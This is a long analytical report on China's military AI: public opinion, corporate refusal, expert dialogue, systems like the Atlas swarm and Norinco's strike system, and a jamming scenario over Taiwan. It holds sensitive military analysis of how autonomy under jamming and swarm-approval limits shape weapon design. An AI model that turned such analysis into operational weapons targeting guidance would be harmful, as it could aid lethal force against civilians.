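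All of these pollsters reach people online, so they miss much of the older and rural population. Jungherr and colleagues set quotas for age, sex and region to make their samples resemble each country's internet users. They also found that people in different countries use the rating scale in only approximately the same way, so a gap of a tenth of a point between two countries means little.

Some of the survey's questions fit China badly. One was whether AI helps parties "communicate more successfully with voters". Chinese respondents rated this positively, at 5.04, although the Communist Party doesn't face competitive national elections. They may have had something else in mind, or answered out of politeness toward the Party.

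Cautious respondents in China have an obvious reason to praise the PLA, but it is less clear how caution would affect their answers about autonomous weapons. The government wants the army to adopt more AI and also says that people must control the technology, so someone trying to give the official answer could choose either end of the scale. Respondents didn't agree with everything put to them, since they were the least likely of the nine publics to endorse statements about AI's dangers.

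Only 6.6 per cent of the Chinese sample said they could not assess any of the six military uses, compared with 28.5 per cent in France. Chinese people may have firmer opinions on the subject, or they may be less comfortable admitting they have none.

Respondents' caution distorts experiments less than ordinary polls. If fear makes everyone report half a point more support for the government, every group's average rises, but the difference between a group that read about targeting errors and a group that didn't should remain. The finding that Chinese people respond to information about risk is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how many of them support the weapons.

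Even sincere opinions can come from the government, through state media. China's censors also decide whether people hear about accidents, such as a drone killing the wrong family. The public might be outraged by such an accident, but that can't restrain the PLA if people never learn of it.

### An army, yes, but which war?

Chinese people can favour a strong military without wanting to use it. Zeller, Sexton and Liu surveyed 2,506 Chinese adults for the Carter Center and Emory University between late October 2025 and New Year's Day 2026 (*Geopolitics Guides Chinese Public Assessment of Neighbors*, 2026). They asked how Beijing should respond if Japan raised its military spending and moved towards allowing itself offensive action. Two-thirds supported higher Chinese military spending and almost as many supported diplomatic protests, but 31 per cent supported a preventive attack on Japan. Asked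 about Ukraine, 44 per cent opposed sending Chinese troops to help Russia and 28 per cent were in favour.

Zeller and colleagues go too far in concluding that the government lacks public support for engaging in foreign conflicts. Of their respondents, 42 per cent favoured continued military support for North Korea, more than favoured any alternative. Most people in China would also not see a war over Taiwan as foreign, since their government teaches them that the island belongs to China.

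News can also shift opinion on the use of force. Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang (2024), in *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War*, ran online experiments with 4,008 people in June 2022 and 3,193 in June 2023. Some participants read an extract from a report by the state news agency Xinhua about Russia's invasion, and a comparison group read one about a Chinese festival. Those who read about the invasion were more willing to see China use force against Taiwan, by 0.21 points on a five-point scale in 2022 and 0.18 in 2023. Their support for using force in general was also 0.17 points higher in 2022, but the smaller difference in 2023 was not statistically significant.

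These effects are modest. The report seems to have made people more confident that force would succeed and less hopeful about a peaceful settlement. When participants also read about Western military aid to Ukraine, support for invading Taiwan fell, but support for military pressure short of invasion hardly changed. A few lines from a state news agency can therefore move opinion in either direction, and the Party controls which reports most people read.

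Leaders in Beijing may still worry about public opinion. Aksoy and colleagues review earlier research in which Chinese citizens disapproved of leaders whose handling of foreign disputes they disliked. But public opinion can press leaders to use force rather than hold back. Aksoy and colleagues also recall that when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022 despite Chinese warnings, many Chinese people were angry that the PLA had not done more to stop her.

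In the studies, citizens say they would disapprove, which gives a leader a reason to pay attention, but none of this evidence shows a leader changing a military decision because of the public. The disputes that have angered the Chinese public were about backing down to foreigners, and nobody has recorded comparable anger about how a Chinese weapon chooses its targets. In a war over Taiwan, the public would more likely demand victory, and a leader under that pressure would have less reason to keep a slow but careful approval procedure.

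### Small families and scarce technicians

China limited most urban couples to one child from about 1980 until 2015, so many of today's soldiers have no brothers or sisters. If such a soldier dies, his parents lose their only child and often the person they expected to support them in old age. Many foreign analysts infer that China's leaders fear casualties and will therefore want machines to do more of the fighting.

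The inference is plausible, but the direct evidence is mixed. After Chinese and Indian soldiers fought hand to hand on their disputed border in June 2020, India announced twenty deaths within a day. China took eight months to name four dead, and a court then jailed a blogger who had questioned the number. The delay and the jailing suggest that officials did not expect the public to take the losses calmly. On the other hand, research that Aksoy and colleagues cite found that telling Chinese respondents about military costs did not change their approval of the government's foreign policy decisions. But survey respondents may react differently when their own children are at risk, and a clash with four acknowledged Chinese deaths is weak evidence of how the public would react to forty thousand.

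Fear of casualties in a country of small families helps explain why the PLA wants uncrewed weapons. It does not explain why the PLA would let them attack without human approval, since a pilot controlling a drone from a bunker 200 kilometres away is equally safe whether he chooses each target or lets the software do it.

A shortage of skilled soldiers would be a better explanation. If a brigade has 600 drones in the air and 30 trained operators, each operator has to watch 20 drones and can't examine every target closely. The brigade can fly fewer drones, train more operators or let the software make more decisions. Relying on software may seem easier because training takes months and technology companies compete for the same young people. But the brigade would also need engineers to test the recognition software and update it when the enemy changes its camouflage, and they are harder to recruit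 than drone pilots.

China will not run out of recruits soon. Births fell from about 18 million in 2016 to about 9.5 million in 2024, but children born in 2024 won't turn 18 until 2042. Even if the PLA then needed half a million recruits a year, it would need only about one in ten of the boys born in 2024. The PLA struggles more to attract and keep people with technical training, which it has tried to do for years by recruiting more university students, especially in science and engineering.

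### Could a company refuse?

American technology workers and companies have sometimes opposed military uses of AI. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic publicly disputed with the Pentagon over restrictions it wanted on military use of its models. Jungherr and colleagues see this dispute as a clash between civilian rules for AI and a state's security demands. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the company challenged in court with mixed results.

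No Chinese company or group of employees is publicly known to have refused work for the PLA on moral grounds, though some may have done so quietly. A firm that doesn't want a military contract can decline to bid, and it has nothing to gain by announcing its objections.

Two Chinese companies have made more limited promises. In October 2022 Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, joined the American firm Boston Dynamics and four others in pledging not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. The signatories said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves. Earlier that year DJI, the world's largest maker of civilian drones, suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine to keep its products out of combat. Neither company criticized the PLA, and a manufacturer's pledge doesn't stop an army from buying robots through a dealer and arming them.

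The policy of military-civil fusion works largely through incentives such as contracts, research money and shared laboratories. In peacetime a private company can usually stay out, though it loses some income and official goodwill. State-owned arms manufacturers do not have that choice. In a war, when refusal would matter most, private companies would also lose much of their freedom to refuse, because the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 allows the authorities to requisition civilian resources and obliges their owners to comply.

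The PLA can use some kinds of AI without the developer's agreement. Several leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their language models, the files needed to run them. A military laboratory can download such a model and adapt it to plan operations without signing a contract or telling the developer. A company's refusal would be more effective for specialized products that need its continuing help, such as a drone's flight software or a custom chip.

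Chinese engineers have shown that they can organize. In 2019 they started an online protest against working from nine in the morning to nine at night, six days a week. It attracted a great deal of support on GitHub, an American site where programmers share code, and several Chinese web browsers soon blocked the page. Joining a protest against weapons for the PLA would be far more dangerous, because the authorities could treat it as an attack on national security.

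### Scientists and campaigners

Chinese-trained AI researchers have doubts about autonomous weapons. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed machine-learning researchers, who rated several military uses of AI from −2 (strongly oppose) to +2 (strongly support). The average rating for lethal autonomous weapons was −0.89 among the 41 who took their first degree in China, −1.24 among the 65 who took it in the United States and −1.46 among the 83 who took it in Europe.

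With samples that small, the gap between the Chinese and American groups could be due to chance. Many of the Chinese graduates may also have been working abroad, where objecting is easier. The Chinese group mildly supported using AI for military logistics (+0.38), so its members objected to a particular kind of weapon and not to all military work.

Some Chinese scientists have made such objections in public. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that human control over AI-enabled weapons had to be sufficient, effective and responsible. That is more demanding than the unqualified "human control" in his government's papers. But he took little risk, because he was addressing all countries and his remarks fitted China's diplomatic position. It would be riskier for a scientist to say publicly that a particular PLA drone failed this standard.

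Many students are also willing to work on military AI. In 2018 the Beijing Institute of Technology picked 31 teenagers from more than 5,000 candidates for a programme on intelligent weapons, the South China Morning Post reported. A few hundred objectors among China's AI researchers would slow the PLA only if they had skills nobody else could supply.

In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) examined official, military and academic writing and found a lively debate about the ethics of AI weapons, conducted within certain assumptions. Participants tend to base ethics on national sovereignty rather than universal rules, and they treat human control as control led by the Party. A scholar in this debate can argue that a weapon is unsafe because commanders might lose control of it, but it is much harder to argue that a weapon is wrong even when the Party controls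 it perfectly.

Campaigners are even more restricted. Since 2017, foreign non-governmental organizations have needed a Chinese sponsor and police registration to open an office in mainland China. A domestic group could probably publicize China's own proposal to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and the state-backed Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament can hold meetings on arms control. But if a group obtained documents about a PLA swarm and demanded its cancellation, its members could face prosecution for leaking state secrets. Campaigners abroad can lobby Chinese diplomats in Geneva, and have learned details there such as the limits of the ban China proposed in 2018. But they can't create the kind of domestic pressure that helped persuade some democracies to give up landmines.

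### What the scholars propose to the Americans

Policy experts have the best access to officials. Since October 2019, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. These are "Track 2" talks, in which scholars and former officials take part but nothing they say commits their governments. The two sides have produced three reports on terminology, which helps when governments can't agree on what "human control" means.

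In the Tsinghua centre's June 2026 collection of essays, Sun Chenghao, a fellow there, proposes that China and the United States build on their agreement that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They could ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, and later extend it to other weapons with a strong deterrent effect. He also wants experts to break nuclear decision-making into steps and identify the risks of AI at each one. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic and advises against rushing into substantive talks between the two militaries.

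Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes a crisis channel with a deliberately narrow job. If an AI system behaved strangely during a confrontation, officials would use the channel to find out whether the problem was real, whether it was spreading and whether someone had faked it. They would exchange a few facts quickly:

- when the incident happened and which sector it affected
- how confident they were about who had caused it
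- any signs of deception
- what they had done to contain it

If a Chinese drone fired on a Japanese ship by mistake, a message saying so, without settling who was to blame, might give Tokyo and Washington a reason to wait an hour before responding. This would only work if the Chinese officials sending it could find out from the PLA what had happened and had permission to admit it. A government could also use such a message to pass off a deliberate attack as a malfunction, and the other side would have little time to check.

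None of these proposals would ban the PLA from using autonomous weapons. Sun's would extend a rule about the most destructive weapons, and Qi's would limit the damage after something went wrong. The participants may have chosen modest aims because they think governments could accept them, which is a sensible approach for people who cannot set policy themselves.

Qi writes that the unofficial talks have had "tangible policy impact", but gives no example. The obvious candidate is the statement on nuclear weapons that Xi and Biden agreed to in Lima in 2024. The experts had been meeting for five years by then and may have made the idea more familiar in Beijing. But an American official had already publicly urged China to make this commitment, so the agreement could easily have happened without the experts.

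The centre also does research for Chinese ministries. It lists those of foreign affairs, science and technology, and finance, but not the defence ministry or the CMC. The list may be incomplete, but it suggests that the scholars' ideas reach the people who write China's position papers more easily than those who write orders for the PLA. Qi seems to recognize this, since he says the next step is to overcome bureaucratic barriers and bring the results into military decisions.

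The official dialogue on AI that Xi and Trump agreed to start could provide better evidence of the scholars' influence. Qi's list of facts to exchange is specific enough that observers could tell if the two governments adopted something like it. If the PLA then helped run the channel, the scholars could fairly claim to have influenced how the military handles accidents, though still not which weapons it uses.

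## The systems China has built, shown and exported

China's arms makers have publicly shown drone swarms, stealth aircraft, ground robots and planning software, and have sold armed drones to dozens of countries. Most public information about these systems comes from the manufacturers or state television, and both have reasons to make the systems look impressive. Nouwens concluded in October 2025 that reliable information was too scarce for anyone to measure accurately how far AI had spread through the PLA.

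### The Atlas swarm

On 25 March 2026 state television broadcast a demonstration of Atlas, a drone swarm made by the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned conglomerate. CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), the broadcaster's summary of the footage, describes the system scouting three similar-looking targets on a test range, picking out the command vehicle and launching drones that locked on to it in flight and hit it. One launch truck carries 48 fixed-wing drones and can launch them all in under two and a half minutes, one every three seconds. A single operator can manage up to 96 drones.

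Zhang Wei, an engineer who narrated part of the footage, said that the swarm had "autonomously identified the command vehicle" and that an "autonomous strike" would follow. The footage also shows an operator at work, but it is unclear whether the operator approved the target or only watched.

The demonstration is good evidence that the launcher and the drones work, but weak evidence about the software. A program choosing at random among three targets would pick the right one a third of the time, and CCTV had no reason to broadcast failed attempts. Someone had presumably also set the software to look for a command vehicle.

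CETC's engineers claim that the drones can keep working together when jammed. In a 2026 state television video, they said the drones can complete the mission "even with zero signal", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). They may have meant the link to the operator, satellite navigation or both. If they were including the operator's link, Atlas could carry on with an attack that nobody could call off.

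The PLA's National University of Defense Technology made a narrower claim in January 2026, after a test in which one soldier controlled more than 200 drones. According to the news site DroneXL (2026), Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, said that an anti-jamming algorithm lets the drones plan their own paths when an enemy jams them. This is different from choosing their own targets, but the drones also divide scouting, decoy and strike roles among themselves, so the soldier directs the overall result and not each aircraft. The PLA itself released these details through a state television programme, according to Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026).

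In September CETC's research institute published a more sober account of Chinese swarms, which Liang (2026) summarized for the state-run Global Times in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*. The institute warned that hundreds of drones flying together can look impressive without being effective in combat, and it complained about hype and duplicated projects. It considered swarms of identical drones mature, including their ability to recover from jamming, but still saw problems with using mixed swarms in jammed areas, finding small targets in cluttered surroundings and adapting tactics to an opponent. CETC sells swarms, so it has little reason to invent these weaknesses, though it may have listed them partly to justify more research funding.

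### Stealth drones and cheap ones

The Hongdu GJ-11 is a stealth attack drone that carries its weapons internally. In November 2026, state television revealed that two of the first women the air force trained as drone operators had hit the target with their first shot in the GJ-11's first live-fire strike, according to the Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026). China has also publicized the drone's flights alongside piloted J-16 and J-20 fighters, according to Newdick's *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* (2026).

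So people were involved in that strike, though an "operator" may aim and fire a weapon or only supervise it. Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, describes the GJ-11 as an aircraft meant to accompany piloted fighters and highly autonomous in navigation, electronic warfare and strikes. Both accounts can be true, because an aircraft that can attack by itself can also wait for an operator's order.

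At the Zhuhai air show in December 2026, the state-owned aircraft maker AVIC displayed two much cheaper drones, the CS-200 and CS-500, which resemble the Iranian Shahed drones that Russia uses against Ukraine. They can crash into their targets or attack in autonomous swarms. AsiaOne's *China displays swarm and strike drones at air show* (2026) repeats Global Times claims that AVIC designed the production lines to make 10,000 drones a year, and possibly up to 100,000. The figures are for factory capacity, not deliveries, and some of the systems at the show were still prototypes.

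The Global Times added that updates based on operational data can improve the drones. It did not claim that the drones rewrite their own software in flight, a capability that would start to meet China's criterion of "evolution".

Norinco, China's largest maker of land weapons, showed armed drones at the Zhuhai air show that can attack a squad or even one soldier. Some are only 20 centimetres wide. The ICRC would ban such a drone if it selected its target without a human, but China's criteria for a ban would not cover it.

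Outsiders sometimes can't tell whether an aircraft on display is a weapon. Just before the show, state television filmed two stealth drones without giving their names or purposes. Chinese internet users guessed that they might be companions for fighters, reconnaissance aircraft or stealthy targets for air defence crews to practise on, as Liang reported in *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention* (2026).

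### Robots on land and under the sea

In February 2025 Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that can do combat-support work autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour. It uses an AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to a Reuters investigation carried by the Taipei Times (2025). Combat support usually means jobs such as moving supplies or clearing obstacles, and no public evidence shows that the P60 can choose what to shoot.

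Robot dogs come closer to being autonomous weapons. State media have published images of Chinese military drills with armed robot dogs made by Unitree, which pledged in 2022 not to arm its general-purpose robots. Unitree did not answer Reuters' questions, so it is unclear whether it knew of this use. The images show that the PLA has tried putting weapons on walking robots, but not whether the robots aimed or fired by themselves. In November 2024 the PLA invited bids for robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives, but Reuters could not find out whether any company had delivered them.

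There is even less evidence about undersea drones. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* mentions that China displayed some at its military parade in September 2025, but a parade shows only the outside of a machine. Kania reported in 2020 that the HN-1, an underwater glider, had taken part in exercises in the South China Sea in 2018, and that fully autonomous submarines still seemed to be a long-term goal.

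*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes navy procurement requests from 2023 and 2024 for AI that recognizes submarines by sonar and helps torpedoes home in on their targets. No public source shows a Chinese undersea drone attacking anything.

### Drones sold abroad

China's best-known armed drone exports are the Wing Loong II, made by AVIC, and the CH-4, made by the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation. By 2020 the CH-4's maker had opened factories for it in Pakistan, Myanmar and Saudi Arabia, according to Kania. Mako describes both drones as mainly remotely piloted, with autonomy limited to navigation and basic targeting. Many foreign armed forces use them, so outsiders have better evidence about them than about anything shown only on a Chinese test range.

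The same family includes an older drone that the Chinese air force calls the GJ-1. Its designer said it can land by itself when it encounters unexpected conditions. This is one of the few public descriptions of what a Chinese armed drone does when something goes wrong, and landing is a cautious response. It is unclear whether "unexpected conditions" include losing contact with the crew.

In November 2019 Mark Esper, then the US defence secretary, accused Chinese manufacturers of selling drones to the Middle East that they advertised as capable of full autonomy, including in strikes. Kania thought Esper probably meant a drone made by Ziyan. An advertisement is weak evidence that a drone is fully autonomous, since a seller may call it autonomous just because it can fly a route without a pilot. Mako found that the armed drones China had exported by June 2026 were not fully autonomous.

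This record is weak evidence of restraint. Mako thinks buyers' demands shaped these drones more than legal caution did, and he sees little reason to expect China to hold back more autonomous models once it has them to sell. Autonomy may also spread through cheap parts. Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, a small Chinese firm, advertises a camera module with "autonomous target recognition" that fits on a small quadcopter, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. If the module works as advertised, a buyer could add target recognition to a drone sold without it.

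### Software that plans and finds targets

The PLA publishes many of its requests for bids, which show its planning software in more detail than parades and trade shows do. Probasco and colleagues used a dataset of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software that predicts political events from news and social media, or that recognizes people in camouflage.

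American doctrine divides an attack into six steps: finding a target, locating and identifying it, tracking it, choosing the weapon and the timing, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the targeting requests covered the first three, and a few covered damage assessment. The study excluded classified documents, left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later research, and found no requests for major weapons, so this pattern is not good evidence that the PLA wants people to choose the weapon and timing and carry out the attack. Many of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that they were experiments. The study does not show whether the PLA adopted software from any of them.

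Requests for language models increased in 2025. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned its rival Qwen. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens over six months, on a procurement site that posts about 25,000 notices a day. According to McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, one unit wanted DeepSeek for translation, drafting documents and analysing flight paths, and a separate document requested a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles.

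Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed in May 2025 that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. If it is true, no staff officer could check about 200 scenarios a second, so a commander would have to trust the software's summary.

PLA researchers have found faults in these models. Experts at an army academy wrote that DeepSeek's R1 model was too big for small drones, and that the smaller V3 sometimes produced unstable or risky tactical plans, such as "over-aggressive target assignments". Some defence institutes complained that tests used too few samples to support firm conclusions. These studies date from 2025, and newer models may have fewer such problems. Other PLA-linked institutions supported DeepSeek but wanted the PLA to verify its performance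 and add oversight that preserved human authority.

Norinco has shown the clearest division of work between people and software. Its Intelligent Precision Strike System sends out drones, tracks targets, draws up strike plans and passes firing data to the weapons. According to the company's video at the 2024 Zhuhai show, the system does almost all of this autonomously, but people give the commands to fire. This puts a person in the loop if each command covers a particular target. Defense One reported in *New products show China's quest to automate battle* that the PLA had recently used the system in an exercise.

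Other systems exist mainly to simulate war. In 2020, the PLA launched the second generation of "War Skull", a wargaming program that can adapt its strategy to different opponents. Defense One wrote that it was uncertain how well the program would apply to real combat. The "AI commander" that Chinese researchers built for simulated campaigns was confined to a laboratory, according to CASAWI.

Such programs may stay out of real headquarters only temporarily. Nouwens writes that better simulations would train troops who have never fought and produce data for a future "command brain". A laboratory that lets software command thousands of simulated battles may be respecting a limit on AI, but it is also collecting the data it would need to remove that limit.

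### Obstacles and choices

Chinese defence experts have given many reasons why their AI falls short. In the articles from 2020 to 2022 that Bresnick read, writers from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still recorded some data on paper and seldom digitized it. Others wrote that exercises were too mild to make up for China's lack of combat data. Even a war might not solve this, because confusion and enemy deception make it hard to label what a sensor saw. China is studying the use of drones in Ukraine more systematically than any other outside power, but it can learn only so much from a war it is not fighting, according to The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026).

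Sensors were another weakness. A senior figure in China's sensor industry wrote that Chinese products were well below the standard of the best foreign ones. Some authors noted that military and civilian ships are hard to tell apart in crowded waters. This would matter in the Taiwan Strait, where a warship may be surrounded by ferries and fishing boats. An operator who approves each attack using the same poor images as the software could make the same mistake.

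Many authors also worried that military links carried too little data and that jamming could cut a drone off from its ground station. Swarms need even more from a network because their drones must constantly share information with each other. Some authors wanted better networks, while others wanted more autonomous drones that would depend less on networks.

The experts wanted the PLA to improve its testing by trying each drone alone and then as part of its swarm. They also wanted common standards for data and algorithms, which the PLA lacked.

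Computing power has become a bigger concern since the United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022. Reuters found 35 patent applications from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and seven universities with a history of defence research that mentioned Nvidia's A100, one of the restricted chips, and 15 that mentioned Huawei's alternative. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested sixteen of Nvidia's restricted H100 chips, according to McFaul and Bresnick. They argue for tighter export controls, while Nvidia says that China has more than enough domestic chips for military use. Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips to China, but sixteen chips is a very small order. A shortage would slow the training of large models more than it would limit a drone, which needs much less computing power to recognize a lorry.

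Some of these obstacles will probably fade sooner than others. The CMC can order its units to digitize their records and follow common standards, and Chinese chips and sensors should improve along with civilian industry. Undersea communications will remain poor because of physics, and realistic combat data will remain scarce unless China fights a war or its simulations become much better.

None of these obstacles shows that the PLA has chosen to hold back. Norinco's strike system is a more likely example of deliberate restraint, because a company that has automated searching, tracking and planning could easily automate the command to fire. But Norinco may have left that command to people because its target recognition makes too many mistakes.

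As the technology improves, it should become clearer whether any human approval the PLA requires reflects a choice or unreliable software. If CETC is right that swarms of identical drones have matured, unreliable software is becoming a weaker explanation. If the PLA keeps requiring approval for each attack by such a swarm, even in exercises with heavy jamming, that would be evidence of a choice. If it drops the requirement as soon as the software works, its earlier caution was probably due only to the software's limits.

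### China's own criteria

China's 2022 proposal would ban an autonomous weapon only if it met all five criteria: it is lethal, no human controls it at any point during the task, it cannot be terminated, it kills indiscriminately, and it evolves beyond human expectations.

| System | A person's role, as shown or described | Best public evidence | Criteria it is known to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas swarm | One operator, exact role unclear | Staged test on state television | Lethality, and perhaps impossibility of termination when jammed |
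| GJ-11 | Operators carried out a strike | State media | Lethality |
| CS-200 and CS-500 | Unknown | Air show and state newspaper | Lethality |
| Armed robot dogs | Unknown | State media images of drills | Lethality |
| P60 vehicle | Unknown | Official statements at its release | None |
| HN-1 glider | Unknown | Reported use in an exercise | None |
| Wing Loong II and CH-4 | A remote crew flies the drone | Widespread foreign service | Lethality |
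| Norinco's strike system | People give the commands to fire | Company video | Lethality, through the weapons it directs |

The ban would cover none of these systems. CETC advertises that Atlas can tell a command vehicle from two similar targets, and a weapon that can do this is not indiscriminate.

China's terms for acceptable weapons are stricter, because they require that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time. If Atlas really keeps attacking without a signal from its operator, it doesn't meet that requirement. This is the sharpest conflict between what China has told other governments and what one of its state-owned companies has claimed. The PLA could avoid the conflict by programming the swarm to break off and fly home when it loses contact, and may already do so.

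CETC has also described the next frontier as "fully autonomous online evolution", in which a swarm would keep learning by itself. Even such a swarm would fall outside the ban as long as its operator could stop it.

### What would prove a breach

The 2022 criteria are not law, so the PLA could ignore them without breaking a treaty. To show that the PLA had departed from China's stated position, other governments would need evidence that a Chinese unit had used a weapon that people could not suspend or did not control.

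The timing of an attack might show that drones chose their own target. Suppose an enemy jams every radio link over a road for ten minutes, and at the end Chinese drones destroy a fuel lorry that turned onto the road only five minutes earlier. No operator could have picked out that lorry, so the drones must have chosen it themselves. China could reply that a satellite or laser link had stayed open, and the enemy would have to publish sensitive details of its jamming to prove otherwise.

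A captured order that allowed drones to keep choosing targets after losing contact would be stronger evidence, because it would show that a commander had permitted this in advance. A tender for a weapon that attacks without approval would show only that part of the PLA wanted one. A patent would prove less, since an inventor can patent a method that nobody builds.

Demonstrations reveal little about how the PLA would set its weapons in a war. Kania reported that a senior designer at another state-owned arms company said commanders would be able to control future cruise missiles in real time or use them in "a fire-and-forget mode". A spectator at a test would see the missile hit its target in either mode. The makers control the conditions on a test range, and they do not need to test publicly what happens when the operator loses contact. They may also exaggerate a weapon's autonomy to impress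 customers or worry rivals, and Kania warns that some Chinese disclosures could be deliberate misdirection.

A foreign defence executive following the Zhuhai show told Reuters that, despite doubts about untested Chinese technology, military rivals eventually "have to assume it's real, and dangerous", according to AsiaOne. An opponent that accepts CETC's claims will prepare for a swarm that keeps fighting without its operator, even if the PLA never intends to use it that way.

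## What would press on these limits in a war

The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, so nobody has seen how well its restrictions on AI would hold in one. Outsiders have to reason from other armies' recent wars, war games with human players, and simulations with language models. None of this is direct evidence about China, but it suggests which restrictions would come under pressure first.

### A swarm that loses its operator

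Suppose China is trying to land troops on Taiwan. A PLA brigade launches 96 armed drones, as many as one Atlas operator can reportedly manage, against mobile anti-ship missile launchers near the island's west coast. Ten minutes before the drones arrive, Taiwanese jamming cuts their link to the operator. From then on, they follow whatever instructions were loaded before take-off.

| Instruction if the link fails | Military cost | Main danger | Who would have had to authorize it beforehand |
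|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: fly home | The attack fails | The PLA's own air defences may fire on the returning drones | The brigade |
| Hold: circle until the link returns | The drones burn fuel and are easy to shoot down | Armed drones come down wherever their fuel runs out | The brigade, within limits of time and area set above it |
| Continue on preset targets | Launchers that have moved escape | Something else may now be at the same spot | The headquarters that approved the target list, probably the theatre command |
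| Let the swarm choose | Low, if the recognition software works | It attacks the wrong things and nobody can stop it | The CMC, or the theatre command with the CMC's permission |

The PLA's rules are secret, so the last column is an inference from how tightly the Party holds command. Only recalling and holding are consistent with China's statement that people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time.

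Telling the drones to return when jammed is the safest instruction, but it gives Taiwan a cheap defence, because one jammer then stops 96 drones as effectively as shooting them all down. Once Taiwan learns this, it will jam constantly, and the brigade will ask for a different instruction before its next launch.

A list of preset targets works well against runways, bridges and fixed radars, but badly against mobile launchers. If the latest image is 15 minutes old and a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour, it could be 10 kilometres away. The obvious remedy is to approve an area instead of a point and let the drones attack any launcher they find inside it. A square two kilometres wide might contain one launcher and a few farm buildings, but a square ten kilometres wide on Taiwan's crowded west coast would almost certainly include a town. A commander can therefore move from preset targets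 to letting the swarm choose its own just by enlarging the approved area.

### From approval to prior permission

Even with a working link, one operator could not approve every attack in time. If he needs ten seconds to look at an image, compare it with the target description and press a button, approving 96 targets would take 16 minutes. Drones that arrive together to overwhelm a defence might finish their attack in two or three minutes, which would give him time to approve at most 18 targets.

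The brigade could keep individual approval by adding people. Six operators could approve all 96 targets in three minutes, and eight could do it in two. But the brigade would then need up to eight trained people for each swarm, and links that can carry 96 clear images through jamming.

It would take less work to let the drones attack unless the operator objects. That puts him on the loop instead of in it, and he can no longer check most of what happens. If the software is wrong about five of the 96 targets and he has time to examine 18 at random, he will on average see about one of the mistakes. He would do better if the software showed him the targets it had identified with the least confidence, but a good decoy is misidentified with high confidence.

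Supervising the drones also requires a communications link. If the brigade expects jamming, its commander has to decide before launch what the drones may attack, where and for how long. The commander is then approving a whole mission rather than each target. At every stage, an officer could truthfully repeat the principle in PLA writing that the commander makes the final decision.

### What pushes towards autonomy

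Ukraine offers the best evidence on jamming. Some of its drones use AI software that can steer them into a target after the operator has lost contact. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot called Mex says he could not have hit an apparent Russian tank 20 kilometres away without an AI-assisted targeting system. According to the website Trench Art, Ukraine began using AI to guide small explosive drones on a large scale in 2025 and extended it to longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

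In most cases a person has still chosen the target. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle 2026, in Norwegian) reports that pilots fly the drones toward the target by hand and software steers the last stretch. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically don't find, select and attack targets entirely on their own. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard described the current stage as "task-level autonomy". Nearly five years of war with heavy jamming have therefore led mainly to automation of the final approach.

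This compromise would help the PLA less around Taiwan. When jamming covers only the last kilometre, a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour spends 36 seconds out of contact, and its target probably hasn't gone far. A drone that crosses 150 kilometres of sea at 180 kilometres an hour is in the air for 50 minutes and could lose contact at any point. Ukrainian and Russian units also avoid jamming by controlling drones through fibre-optic cable, but the cable usually reaches no more than a few tens of kilometres. The PLA could launch from ships closer to the coast, but that would put the ships at risk.

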